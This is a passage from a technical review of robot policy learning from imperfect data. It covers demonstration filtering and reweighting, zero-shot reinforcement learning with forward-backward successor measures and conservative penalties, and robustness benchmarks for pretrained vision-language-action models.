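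Some filters made matters worse. The variability filter was designed to favour demonstrations with varied actions, so it always ranked shaky ones above clean ones. Filters that used only actions could not detect the early releases. Bedi had chosen that defect partly because such filters would miss it, so the more informative result is that detecting it helped so little. The best filter ranked 86% of pairs correctly but recovered only about a third of the lost success.

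The success rates are rough estimates because each policy was trained only three times. The smoothness filter detected minor defects no better than chance, yet it seemed to recover nearly all the lost performance. This is more likely to be luck than a real benefit. The policy was a small network with no pretraining, so one might hope that a large pretrained policy would avoid copying mistakes.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found no sign that pretraining on data from many robots had taught π0, a vision-language-action model, to ignore bad examples. The model succeeded significantly more often when researchers removed the harmful demonstrations before fine-tuning than when they used all of them.

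On a box-tucking task, however, selecting for high-quality demonstrations could lower success, because the neatest ones used a strategy that failed easily when the robot tried it. Selecting demonstrations by their estimated effect on the policy's success avoided this problem.

### Choosing demonstrations by their effect

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, also judge demonstrations by what they do to the policy. They begin with a few *validation* demonstrations of the desired behaviour and a policy trained on all the data. For each recorded state and action, they compute the gradient g, the direction in which training on that example would move the policy's weights, scaled to length 1. The example's score is

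score(s, a) = max over validation examples (s*, a*) of g(s*, a*) · g(s, a)

A high score means that learning from the example would also improve the policy's prediction for at least one moment of the validation demonstrations. Taking the maximum instead of the average keeps an example of reaching from scoring lower for being unlike an example of grasping.

The method then averages the scores over each trajectory and keeps the best trajectories. When Lee and colleagues selected single moments instead, they got many near-identical examples of grasping and few of reaching, and the resulting policies did worse. Keeping too few trajectories also reduced coverage, so they recommend trying several subset sizes.

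In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed recordings, 99.4% of the data the method selected came from successful ones. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing filter. On a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. In these tests, the method was given the number of successful recordings and kept exactly that many. A developer who had recorded which attempts failed could have removed those recordings without using gradients.

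In their other banana experiment, the scores are harder to replace with a simple label. The data were 80 successful demonstrations with a peach, a mango, a snack and a packet of gum, and the robot had to pick up and place a banana. Training on the highest-scoring half gave a 93.3% success rate, well above the rate from training on all 80. The demonstrations had no obvious faults, so their quality depended on the task the policy had to learn.

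### Filter, reweight or label?

A developer who can score demonstrations has three ways to use the scores in training. *Filtering* drops the low-scoring data. *Reweighting* keeps all the data but gives high-scoring examples more weight in the loss. *Conditioning* adds a quality label to the policy's input, so the policy learns what both good and bad behaviour look like. The developer then sets the label to "good" when the robot is in use.

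Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, compared all three on the vision-language-action models π0.5, SmolVLA and X-VLA. They further pretrained each model on 5,000 simulated demonstrations from human operators, who sometimes hesitated or took detours. They then fine-tuned it on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks.

They scored each short stretch of a recording by the progress it made, and each episode by the share of its stretches that made progress. Reweighting gave each example a weight of min(exp(10Δ), 2), where Δ is its progress. Filtering kept the better half. Conditioning added a label from 1 to 5 to the robot's instruction and used label 5 for fine-tuning and testing.

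| Success on 24 tasks | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 8.8% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Pretraining on all demonstrations equally | 57.4% | 5.1% | 25.8% |
| Pretraining with episode quality labels | 58.0% | 8.8% | 27.8% |

For π0.5 and X-VLA, using the imperfect demonstrations mattered far more than how the training handled their quality. Part of the gain from using them comes from the close match between the two stages, which shared the same simulated robot and objects. SmolVLA had the largest relative gain from conditioning but still failed more than 90% of the time. When Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds per model, conditioning beat plain copying in six of nine cases, tied in one and lost in two.

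No method was best in every case. Filtering worked better than conditioning for X-VLA, but the reverse was true for SmolVLA. Conditioning usually worked better with one label per episode, and filtering usually worked better when applied to short stretches, but both patterns reversed for some models and scoring rules.

Whether filtering helped could also depend on the scoring rule. One rule was based mostly on the object's movement, so it barely distinguished reaching for the object from hesitating. When this rule was used to filter short stretches of data for X-VLA, the policy did 3 points worse than with a random half of the data. A rule that scored the approach and the handling of the object separately beat random selection by 2.6 points.

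On a real robot arm with ten tasks, simulated pretraining raised π0.5's success rate from 9.6% to 31.7%, and quality labels raised it only to 32.5%. The operators' faults were mild, so the results do not show that quality can be ignored when demonstrations contain consistent errors such as Bedi's early releases.

#### Scores without a definition of progress

Yan and colleagues could measure progress because the simulator recorded the position of every object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*, propose a score for data without such records. A network receives the observation and the recorded actions, and has to pick out the image features that really followed from a pool of candidates. If it gives the true outcome a probability p among N candidates, the score is

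T = log(pN)

A random guess gives p = 1/N and a score of zero. With N = 100 candidates and p = 0.5, the score is log 50, or about 3.9. Examples with higher scores get more weight, but the weights are limited so that a few examples don't dominate training.

Zhang and colleagues argue that hesitant or clumsy actions score lower because their outcomes tend to be less distinctive. That is plausible for hesitation, but dropping an object is a mistake with a very distinctive outcome, so this kind of score could give it extra weight.

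*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) argues against reducing a demonstration's quality to a single number. It trains policies with written comments on each demonstration's progress and mistakes, which can distinguish a slow but correct movement from a fast and wrong one.

### Losing the examples of recovery

Filtering demonstrations by a quality score can remove useful data. A demonstration in which the operator fumbles and then corrects the mistake looks worse than a smooth one, but it may be the only recording from which a cloned policy can learn to recover from its own errors.

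*How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams handled poor data in a robotics competition that allowed no extra data. The winning team had about 100 new demonstrations per adaptation set for the final and dropped the shortest and longest 5%. The long ones contained some recoveries but far more hesitation and error, and the team judged that the policy would learn the errors more readily than the recoveries. The team kept the rejected demonstrations to check whether further training was erasing older skills.

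The second-place team used every demonstration and scored 69.1 out of 100, against the winner's 71.0. The teams used different pretrained models and training schedules, so the small gap cannot show how much filtering contributed.

A demonstration's length can also be a misleading sign of its quality. In the parcel-scanning task, the robot had to turn over parcels that lay face down, which took longer. Another team searched the longer half of the demonstrations for these cases and trained on them twice as often. A strict length filter would have removed some of the recordings most needed for the task.

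Wang and colleagues therefore argue for judging segments within an episode, so that training could leave out a fumble but keep the correction. Yan and colleagues' results give this limited support. Filtering short stretches usually worked at least as well as filtering whole episodes, but they labelled the stretches by immediate progress, which they warn may undervalue recovery and necessary preparation. When Lee and colleagues selected single moments, they lost much of the variety in the data. A segment has to be long enough to contain a whole correction, and the selection has to keep every phase of the task.

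Labelling segments by hand takes a lot of work, so some developers create recoveries deliberately. *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which won another competition, placed a simulated robot in a failed position, such as gripping the wrong part of a bottle, and recorded an expert program correcting it. The training data left out the actions that had led to the failure. When training on these recordings, the developers kept a fixed share of ordinary demonstrations in every batch so that the policy still trained on the normal course of the task.

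Another compromise is to use different data at different stages of training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that π0's developers pretrained it on diverse data from many robots to teach robustness and recovery, then used curated demonstrations to teach precision. This resembles what worked in DMC-VB, where mediocre recordings trained the encoder and a few expert ones trained the policy. But π0's pretraining also trains the part that outputs actions, so it can pass on poor behaviour as well as useful features.

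## Can an agent serve a new reward without further training when its data are poor?

An agent can serve a new reward without further training, even from a small and uneven dataset, if the dataset contains the actions the task needs and the training method does not overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. SMART and Premier-TACO could pretrain on random data because better data followed, but *zero-shot reinforcement learning* has no second training stage. The agent pretrains on recorded transitions (s, a, s′) without rewards. A user then specifies a reward, often by scoring up to 10,000 recorded states, and the agent must produce a policy immediately.

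Most tests change only the reward and keep the one body and set of physical rules that the agent has already learned. Most also supply the simulator's state instead of images, so the agent doesn't have to find the body in a picture.

### Separating visits from rewards

Reinforcement-learning algorithms often estimate a *Q-value*, Q(s, a), the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following a policy π from then on. A Q-value applies to only one reward function. To reuse what it has learned for a new reward function, the agent needs to store information about where its actions lead separately from the rewards it receives there.

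The *successor measure* stores where actions lead. For each state x, it gives the expected number of future visits to x, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, a, x) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ₊₁ = x), starting from s with action a and then following π

γ is the discount factor. The Q-value for any reward r is the sum of M(s, a, x) · r(x) over all states x.

Suppose an agent lives in three rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 3. The actions *left* and *right* move it by one room, or leave it where it is if it walks into an end wall. With γ = ½ and a policy that always goes right, the discounted visits from room 2 are:

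| First action in room 2 | Visits to room 1 | Visits to room 2 | Visits to room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0 | 0 | 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 |
| left | 1 | ½ | ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½ |

If room 3 pays 1 per visit and the others pay nothing, going right is worth 2 and going left is worth ½.

A walker's state is continuous, so a table can't have an entry for every state. *Successor features* replace each row of the table with a short vector. An encoder φ describes each state by d features, and ψ(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of the features of future states. If the reward is a sum of the features with weights z, r(s) = φ(s)·z, then Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·z. In the rooms example, φ could be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for the three rooms, and ψ(s, a) would then be a row of the table.

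### From a reward to a policy

The table above describes a policy that always goes right, which is bad if the reward is in room 1. The agent therefore needs predictions for many policies and a way to find the policy that suits each reward.

The *forward-backward* method, or FB, does both with two networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a *task vector* z, and the backward network B takes a possible future state x. Training makes their product match the successor measure of a policy π_z:

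M(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(x) · ρ(x)

where ρ(x) is the share of the data that state x makes up. Putting this into the formula for the Q-value gives

Q(s, a) ≈ Σₓ r(x) · F(s, a, z)·B(x) · ρ(x) = F(s, a, z)·z, with z = Σₓ ρ(x) r(x) B(x)

The task vector is the reward-weighted average of the backward features over the data. The policy for this reward picks the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)·z. During pretraining, the algorithm draws many task vectors at random and trains the policy and both networks on all of them.

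If each room makes up a third of the data, exact backward features for the rooms are B(1) = (3, 0, 0), B(2) = (0, 3, 0) and B(3) = (0, 0, 3). When only room 3 gives a reward, z = ⅓ · B(3) = (0, 0, 1). The forward features in room 2 are the rows of the table, (0, 0, 2) for right and (1, ½, ½) for left. Their dot products with z are 2 and ½, so the agent goes right.

When only room 1 gives a reward, z = (1, 0, 0). The forward network now predicts the visits of a policy that goes left, giving (2, 0, 0) for left and (½, ½, 1) for right. The products are again 2 and ½, but left now has the larger one, even though no weights have changed between the two tasks.

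Real bodies have far more states than the method has features, so the method is exact only for rewards that are weighted sums of those features. FB learns the features and the policies together. Other successor-feature methods learn the features φ first, then find the weights z by linear regression of the reward on φ.

### An action missing from the data

Suppose the recordings contain every action in every room except left in room 2, and that room 3 pays the reward. The algorithm updates each value towards a target:

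target for Q(s, a) = r(s′) + γ · Q(s′, π_z(s′))

The next state s′ comes from the recording, but the current policy chooses the next action. The target for going right from room 1 therefore depends on what the policy would do in room 2, even if no recording shows the result of that action.

A neural network gives some output for left in room 2 anyway. Suppose it outputs F = (1, ½, 3), which gives a value of 3 when the true value is ½. Going right is worth only 2, so the policy goes left to room 1, then right to room 2, and repeats this without ever reaching the reward. The error also spreads, because the target for going right from room 1 becomes ½ × 3 = 1½ instead of 1.

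If the network had underestimated the value of going left, the policy would have ignored that action and the error would have done no harm. But because the policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, it favours actions whose values are overestimated. An agent that could practise would go left, receive no reward and correct the estimate, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset never gets that correction.

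Jeen, Bewley and Cullen found this failure in trained FB agents in their 2023 paper *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*. They used a maze in which the agent moves a small mass by tilting the floor, and varied the size and quality of the dataset. The agent predicted higher values as the dataset got smaller or poorer, although its policies earned little reward.

They also built a larger version of the three-room problem by deleting every leftward action from a good maze dataset. The remaining recordings contained enough information to reach two goals, but plain FB reached neither.

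### Penalising unrecorded actions

Jeen and colleagues adapted a remedy from *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), an offline method for a single task. They add a penalty to the FB loss, which apart from a term that keeps the choice of actions varied is

α · [average F(s, a, z)·z over highly valued actions − average F(s, a, z)·z over recorded actions]

The first average covers actions that the current network rates highly, whether or not they appear in the data. The method adjusts the strength α automatically during training. In room 2, the penalty lowers the 3 for left and raises the 2 for right until left no longer looks better. The method applies the penalty to many random task vectors because the user's reward is still unknown. With the penalty, the agent reached both goals in the maze without leftward actions.

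This version is *value-conservative*. A *measure-conservative* version replaces the last z in each product with B(x), so it lowers the predicted number of visits to future states. Neither version can supply missing information. If the reward were in room 1, going left from room 2 would be correct, but a conservative agent would avoid it.

The main tests used data that three exploration methods had collected in four simulated environments: the walker, a quadruped, the maze and a robot arm. RND seeks out unfamiliar states, DIAYN learns a set of distinct behaviours, and the third method acts at random. Jeen and colleagues kept 100,000 transitions from each dataset and tested 17 tasks, then repeated the comparison with the full datasets. The table gives interquartile means.

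| Pretraining data | Plain FB | Measure-conservative | Value-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small datasets, all three combined | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full RND | 389 | 396 | 390 |
| Full DIAYN | 269 | 283 | 280 |
| Full random | 111 | 133 | 131 |

On the small datasets, the value-conservative agent scored about 50% more than plain FB and 20% more than CQL, although CQL trained separately on each task with the rewards available. The gain over plain FB was larger on small RND datasets, where the agent scored 2.5 times as much, but nearly every method did badly on small random ones.

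The penalty did not lower the average score on the full datasets, where the data were good. Its advantage over plain FB shrank as the RND dataset grew from 100,000 to ten million transitions, because more of the policy's chosen actions appeared in the data. But even with the penalty, agents pretrained on the full random dataset scored only about a third as much as those pretrained on the full RND dataset, since avoiding overestimation does not make up for states missing from the data.

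Data from an agent practising a single task were even harder to learn from. On the walker and half-cheetah recordings of another benchmark, D4RL, plain FB reached only 10% of CQL's score, the measure-conservative version about 56% and the value-conservative version about 68%. Jeen and colleagues suspect that the penalty's strength needs more careful tuning on such narrow data.

Further training did not easily make up for pretraining on poor data. In the doctoral thesis that followed, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), models pretrained on 100,000 random transitions were trained further on the full RND dataset. After 250,000 steps, they did no better than models trained from scratch. In a separate test, no method consistently improved on its starting performance after 250,000 steps of online practice.

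#### Leaving unrecorded actions out altogether

A penalty discourages overestimated actions but still lets the network evaluate them. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found that this leaves much of the error in place. A successor measure cannot be negative, and its total over all states is 1/(1−γ), which is 2 in the three rooms, but the faulty estimate for left adds up to 4½. In agents trained on RND recordings of the walker, they found many negative values and others that were enormous. The measure-conservative penalty moved the values towards a plausible range but did not remove the errors.

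Their method, BREEZE, computes each target from recorded actions only. It trains a separate network V(s, z) on the values of these actions with a loss that punishes underestimates more than overestimates, so V approaches the value of the best recorded action. In room 2 that action is right, worth 2, so the target for room 1 is the correct value of 1. The policy then chooses actions in proportion to

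μ(a | s) · exp(α [F(s, a, z)·z − V(s, z)])

where μ(a | s) is how often action a appears in state s in the data and α here sets how strongly the policy favours high values. An action that never appears gets probability zero, whatever its predicted value.

BREEZE scored best or nearly best in tests on exploration data and a simulated kitchen, including those with small datasets. It also uses more expressive networks, so these scores do not isolate the effect of leaving out unrecorded actions. Simply enlarging plain FB's networks did not help.

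### Learning the features without a policy

Overestimation can damage the features as well as the policy, because FB trains them together. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) train them separately in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*. Their method, RLDP, first trains the encoder φ to predict its own future features over five recorded steps, using a loss much like SMART's forward loss. This training uses only recorded actions, so value estimates for unrecorded actions never affect the encoder. RLDP then freezes the encoder and learns the successor features and policies on top of it.

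Forward prediction alone made the features of different states increasingly similar during training, even though it did not collapse completely. This matters more in zero-shot learning than it would with a downstream training stage. If rooms 1 and 3 had the same features, no task vector could reward one without rewarding the other. RLDP therefore adds a second loss:

‖ E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ] − I ‖²

Here E is the average over the data and I is the identity matrix. The loss is zero when the d features are all equally strong and none duplicates another. Even a weight of 0.01 on this loss improved returns significantly.

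Jajoo and colleagues compared RLDP with FB and a newer method, PSM, which also learns features by predicting the successor measures of many policies. All methods used RND recordings and 512 features. The table shows the published scores, averaged over four tasks per environment.

| Environment | Untrained encoder | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
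| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Maze | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
| All 16 tasks | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

The three trained encoders are effectively tied overall, but RLDP is clearly worse on the walker. Most of that gap comes from the flipping task, where FB scored 977 and RLDP 493. A simpler objective can therefore match the complex ones on average but still do much worse on a particular task.

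The more relevant comparison here used narrow data, D4RL recordings of three bodies. RLDP beat all the other methods on five of six datasets, over ten seeds. Jajoo and colleagues gave every method an extra loss that kept its policy close to the recorded actions, so the differences come mainly from the features. Performance fell when they also trained the encoder on value-based targets like FB's, which supports their explanation that unrecorded actions had been damaging the features. These experiments do not show that RLDP would work on narrow data without the extra loss.

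### Choosing the task vectors

Agents usually train on task vectors drawn uniformly from all directions. With hundreds of features, most of these directions describe rewards the agent can hardly influence, so all policies earn almost the same reward and training noise hides the small differences between them. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* instead derives the vectors from recorded behaviour. The method sums the discounted features along a stretch of a recording and scales the result to length 1, which gives the task that rewards that stretch most. This raised zero-shot performance by 20% on average across several methods and environments.

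A small dataset may contain too few behaviours for this to work as well. When Jeen and colleagues drew the vectors for their conservative penalty only from recorded states, the score on the small datasets fell from 148 to 108, barely above plain FB. The result is a reason for caution more than a contradiction, because they changed only the penalty's vectors rather than the whole set of practice tasks.

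The data also affect z, the vector that the agent computes for the user's reward. Because z is an average over recordings, frequently visited states dominate it. With a limited number of features, z may describe the reward well in those states but badly in a rarely visited region that matters for the task. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this after pretraining. The method uses F and B to estimate how much more often a candidate policy would visit each recorded state than the state appears in the data, weights the rewards accordingly, and adjusts z to raise the estimated return.

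The search for a better z leaves the networks' weights fixed but takes some computation. It raised FB's average score on 16 Control Suite tasks from 592.5 to 627.2. On harder maze and manipulation tasks, it raised the success rate only from 45% to 47%. The Control Suite data came from RND and had wide coverage, so the larger gain doesn't show that the search helps when data are poor.

### Improving once on the recorded behaviour

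A more cautious approach is to predict what happens when the recorded behaviour continues, and to improve on that behaviour only once. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, published such a method in November 2026, called spectral universal advantage features. An action's *advantage* is how much more it earns than the recorded policy's average in the same state. SUAF splits this into an immediate part, which it computes directly from the reward, and a delayed part:

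delayed advantage = γ/(1−γ) · Σᵢ σᵢ fᵢ(s, a) ⟨gᵢ, r⟩

Each gᵢ is a pattern over future states and actions, and ⟨gᵢ, r⟩ measures how strongly the new reward matches it. The feature fᵢ describes how the current action changes future visits to that pattern, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. A new reward changes only ⟨gᵢ, r⟩. If the network can hold only k patterns, keeping those with the largest σᵢ gives the smallest average error over all possible rewards.

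The training targets use the recorded policy's next action, so an overestimated action cannot spread its error as it did in the three rooms. The last step can still choose such an action if it takes the one with the highest advantage. Scaling up the recorded probabilities of good actions instead avoids this. Because the policy is improved only once, it may stay far from optimal when the recorded behaviour is poor.

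On the ordinary tests, SUAF had the best average in one of four continuous environments and came second in the other three. Tang and colleagues then held out some rewards and retrained every method, keeping the body and physics the same. The table shows results on the held-out rewards.

| Environment | FB | Best other method | SUAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, return | 177 | 270 | 271.5 |
| Cheetah, return | 388 | 530 | 573 |
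| Ant in a maze, success | 14% | 28.5% | 30.5% |
| Moving a cube, success | 1% | 15.5% | 17% |

SUAF clearly beats FB in three of the four environments, but in all four its lead over the best other method is smaller than the variation between seeds. The evidence is stronger in three small grid worlds, where SUAF achieved 87%, 64% and 30% of the possible improvement over the recorded policy on held-out rewards, compared with 47%, 39% and 9% for the best alternatives. None of these tests varied the quality of the data, so they do not show whether SUAF works better on poor data than the conservative methods do.

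### Hidden states and changed physics

Even good recordings may not show the agent everything it needs. If rooms 1 and 3 looked the same, they would have the same backward features, and a reward for room 3 would produce the same task vector as a reward for room 1. The agent also couldn't tell which room it was in. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, call these failures *task misidentification* and *state misidentification*.

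One study trained agents on three simulated bodies and either added noise to the observations or blanked them out 20% of the time. In five of the six combinations of body and corruption, plain FB scored less than half as much as it did with complete observations. The study then gave F, B and the policy separate memory networks that summarise the last 32 observations and actions. This version matched or beat the alternatives in all six combinations and nearly restored full performance on the quadruped.

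The same study is one of the few that change the physics. Its agents pretrained on bodies with 0.5 or 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, without being told which. At the usual values, which lie between the two training settings, plain FB matched an agent trained on those exact conditions for two of the three bodies. At double the usual values, outside the training range, it did worse than an agent trained on those conditions for all three. Memory helped most at these doubled values, on the cheetah and the quadruped. All the recordings had wide coverage, so the combination of changed physics and poor data remains untested.

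Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, explain why plain FB struggles when its data mix several environments. If a door is on the left in some recordings and on the right in others, FB averages the futures and may learn a policy that suits neither layout. They add a transformer that reads a short recording of random movement in the new environment and summarises its physics in a vector h, which the forward network receives as an extra input. Another version also draws the training task vectors from directions near h, so different environments use different regions of the task space.

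| Change at test time | Plain FB | Given a label for each training environment | Summary h, with nearby task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New room layouts | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| New mazes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| New wind directions, walking ant | 250 | 50 | 640 |
| Lower friction, manipulation | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

The agent with labels did very well in its training environments, scoring 0.95 on the manipulation task, but failed under every new condition. A label identifies a known environment but does not describe its physics, so the network cannot use it to generalise to new environments.

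The method with h needs no retraining, but it does need a new recording, and random movement may provide too little information in a more complex environment. Its theory also assumes that the pretraining data cover the states and actions in the test. All environments must have the same state and action spaces, which rules out most new bodies.

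## Have large pretrained robot policies overcome these limits?

Large pretrained policies have eased these limits but not removed them. They can learn a new task from fewer demonstrations than a policy trained on that task alone, and they usually perform better when the scene changes. But many still fail often when the camera position, the robot's starting pose or the target object's position is unfamiliar.

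Pretraining datasets have grown enormously. SMART used two million recorded steps from five simulated tasks. Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many laboratories, contains more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Many developers also build their policies on vision-language models. They hope that training on so many scenes and objects will mean a new task is rarely far from something the policy has already learned.

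### 1,700 hours of demonstrations

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), is an unusually careful test of this idea. A *large behaviour model* is a policy pretrained on demonstrations of many tasks. The TRI team used about 1,695 hours of demonstrations. It collected 545 hours itself, covering 532 tasks and mostly using real two-armed robots, and took the other 1,150 hours from Open X-Embodiment.

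The team fine-tuned a copy of the pretrained network on each task and compared it with a network of the same design trained only on that task. Both had an image encoder pretrained on captioned photographs, so the comparison, like Cowling's, measures the value of pretraining on robot data. On real-robot tasks, the team trained the single-task networks for 100,000 steps and fine-tuned the pretrained ones for 30,000, so too little training on the task is unlikely to explain the difference.

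The evaluation consisted of 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people running the real trials did not know which policy they were testing, and the order was random. They recreated each starting arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a reference image. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition on real robots, and usually 200 in simulation.

The table shows how often the pretrained policy was significantly better than the single-task policy. The simulated shifts changed the lighting, camera and textures, and sometimes added objects. The real-world shifts used a different robot station, or unfamiliar objects and clutter.

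| Tasks | Usual conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Short, simulated, included in pretraining | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Short, real, included in pretraining | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 comparisons |
| Short, simulated, held out | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Long, simulated, held out | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Long, real, held out | 2 of 5 | not tested |

Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned policies beat the single-task ones in every condition. The evidence that their advantage grows under distribution shift comes mainly from the short simulated tasks. Both kinds of policy rarely finished the long tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple, so their success rates could differ only slightly. When the TRI team counted completed steps instead, the pretrained policy was better on four of the five long simulated tasks, with and without a shift.

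Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. When real robots had to set a breakfast table, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them, which never completed the task. Overall, the team estimates that pretrained policies need three to five times less data to match policies trained from scratch. On Cowling's much simpler ball-and-basket task, the benefit of pretraining had disappeared by 100 demonstrations, so the reduction probably depends on how hard the task is.

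When only 15% of the fine-tuning data was available, more pretraining data steadily improved performance on held-out tasks. The team compared versions pretrained on a quarter, half and all of its own tasks, and on all of them plus the external data, and each increase helped. With plenty of fine-tuning data, a smaller pretraining set may be enough.

#### Without fine-tuning

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policies had no consistent advantage over single-task policies, even on tasks from their own pretraining data. In simulation under the usual conditions, they were significantly better on three of 16 tasks and worse on four. On real robots, they were significantly better in none of eight comparisons and worse in three. The team suspects that the small language encoder was part of the cause, because the policies did not follow instructions reliably.

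On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy did much worse than the single-task policy, succeeding only 33.5% of the time. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position. The pretraining recordings included pauses before the operator began to move, so the robot's failure to move may be the same failure that Cowling saw.

The study's statistical tests account for chance differences between trials but not between training runs. After testing, the team also discovered that its software had scaled some pretraining data with values meant for another data source. In a smaller check, a correctly scaled model did better under distribution shift, so the study probably understates how robust such a policy can be.

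### High scores on familiar scenes

Developers of vision-language-action models often report scores on 40 LIBERO tasks, in four suites of ten. They typically train the models on demonstrations of these same tasks, and the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by small changes in object positions. A policy can therefore score well by repeating movements it has memorised.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three well-known models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, under larger changes. Policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks mostly failed when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. With objects moved, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time in its best suite, where OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

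In some failures, the robot seems to repeat memorised movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it picked up the bottle as before. One policy could put a bowl on a stove and turn on the stove as separate tasks, but failed when the instruction asked for both. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common each failure is.

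#### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 variations of the LIBERO tasks, each with one of seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for some of the policies tested in the paper. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method. The last column shows a newer result from *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) for ABot-M0, which was trained on LIBERO and tested on all the variations without further training.

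| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on varied scenes | ABot-M0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard LIBERO) | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.6% | – | 96.75% |
| Camera position | 0.8% | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 65.67% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 60.77% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 83.86% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 94.92% |
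| Background | 34.8% | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 94.05% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 90.19% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% | 79.08% |
| All variations | 15.6% | 53.6% | 67.9% | 79.5% | 80.03% |

The policies handled changes in appearance much better than changes in geometry. Unlike new lighting or a new background, a new camera position or starting pose changes the relation between what the robot sees and how it has to move. For several policies, adding objects also lowered performance only a little, but moving the target object lowered it a lot.

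The policies resist new lighting partly because the robot has a camera on its wrist, which is close to the object and so shows less of the room. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero.

High scores with reworded instructions were partly misleading, because the behaviour of some policies depended little on the instruction. Removing the instruction entirely left OpenVLA-OFT's performance about the same on one suite and reduced it markedly only on the long tasks. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell to almost zero, and the robot often reached for the original object.

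Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials per condition, and consistently found fewer successes than if the effects of the two changes were independent. Suppose a policy keeps 60% of its successes after a camera change and 40% after a change of starting pose. If the effects were independent, it would keep 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% when both changed. Results for single changes therefore make a policy look more reliable than it would be in a real room, where several things may differ at once.

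#### How much has improved?

Fei and colleagues raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall score from 67.9% to 79.5% by training it on more than 20,000 recordings of successful attempts in varied scenes. Success with a new camera position rose by 37 percentage points. However, the same software produced the training and test variations, so the policy had trained on changes similar to those in the test. Varied training scenes may have had a similar effect in Schneider and colleagues' experiments.

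ABot-M0 reached a similar overall score without such training, and it succeeded twice as often from an unfamiliar starting pose. That is clear progress, although four in ten of those attempts still failed. It is unclear whether robot pretraining caused the improvement. Ma and colleagues skipped the usual pretraining on robot data when they trained ABot-M0 for RoboTwin, and they do not mention it for LIBERO. If they skipped it there too, it cannot have caused the improvement.

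A larger vision-language model did not always help either. In the RoboTwin experiments, the average success rate rose from 80.6% with a model of 0.8 billion parameters to 84.1% with two billion and 85.5% with four billion, then fell to 83.8% with nine billion. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small drop with the largest model may be due to chance.

#### Faults in sensors and motors

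In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (November 2026) extended the tests to faults between the robot and its policy, such as delayed commands. They tested seven policies in 93,800 trials, using 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths each. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without a disturbance and from 39.68% to 62.68% with one.

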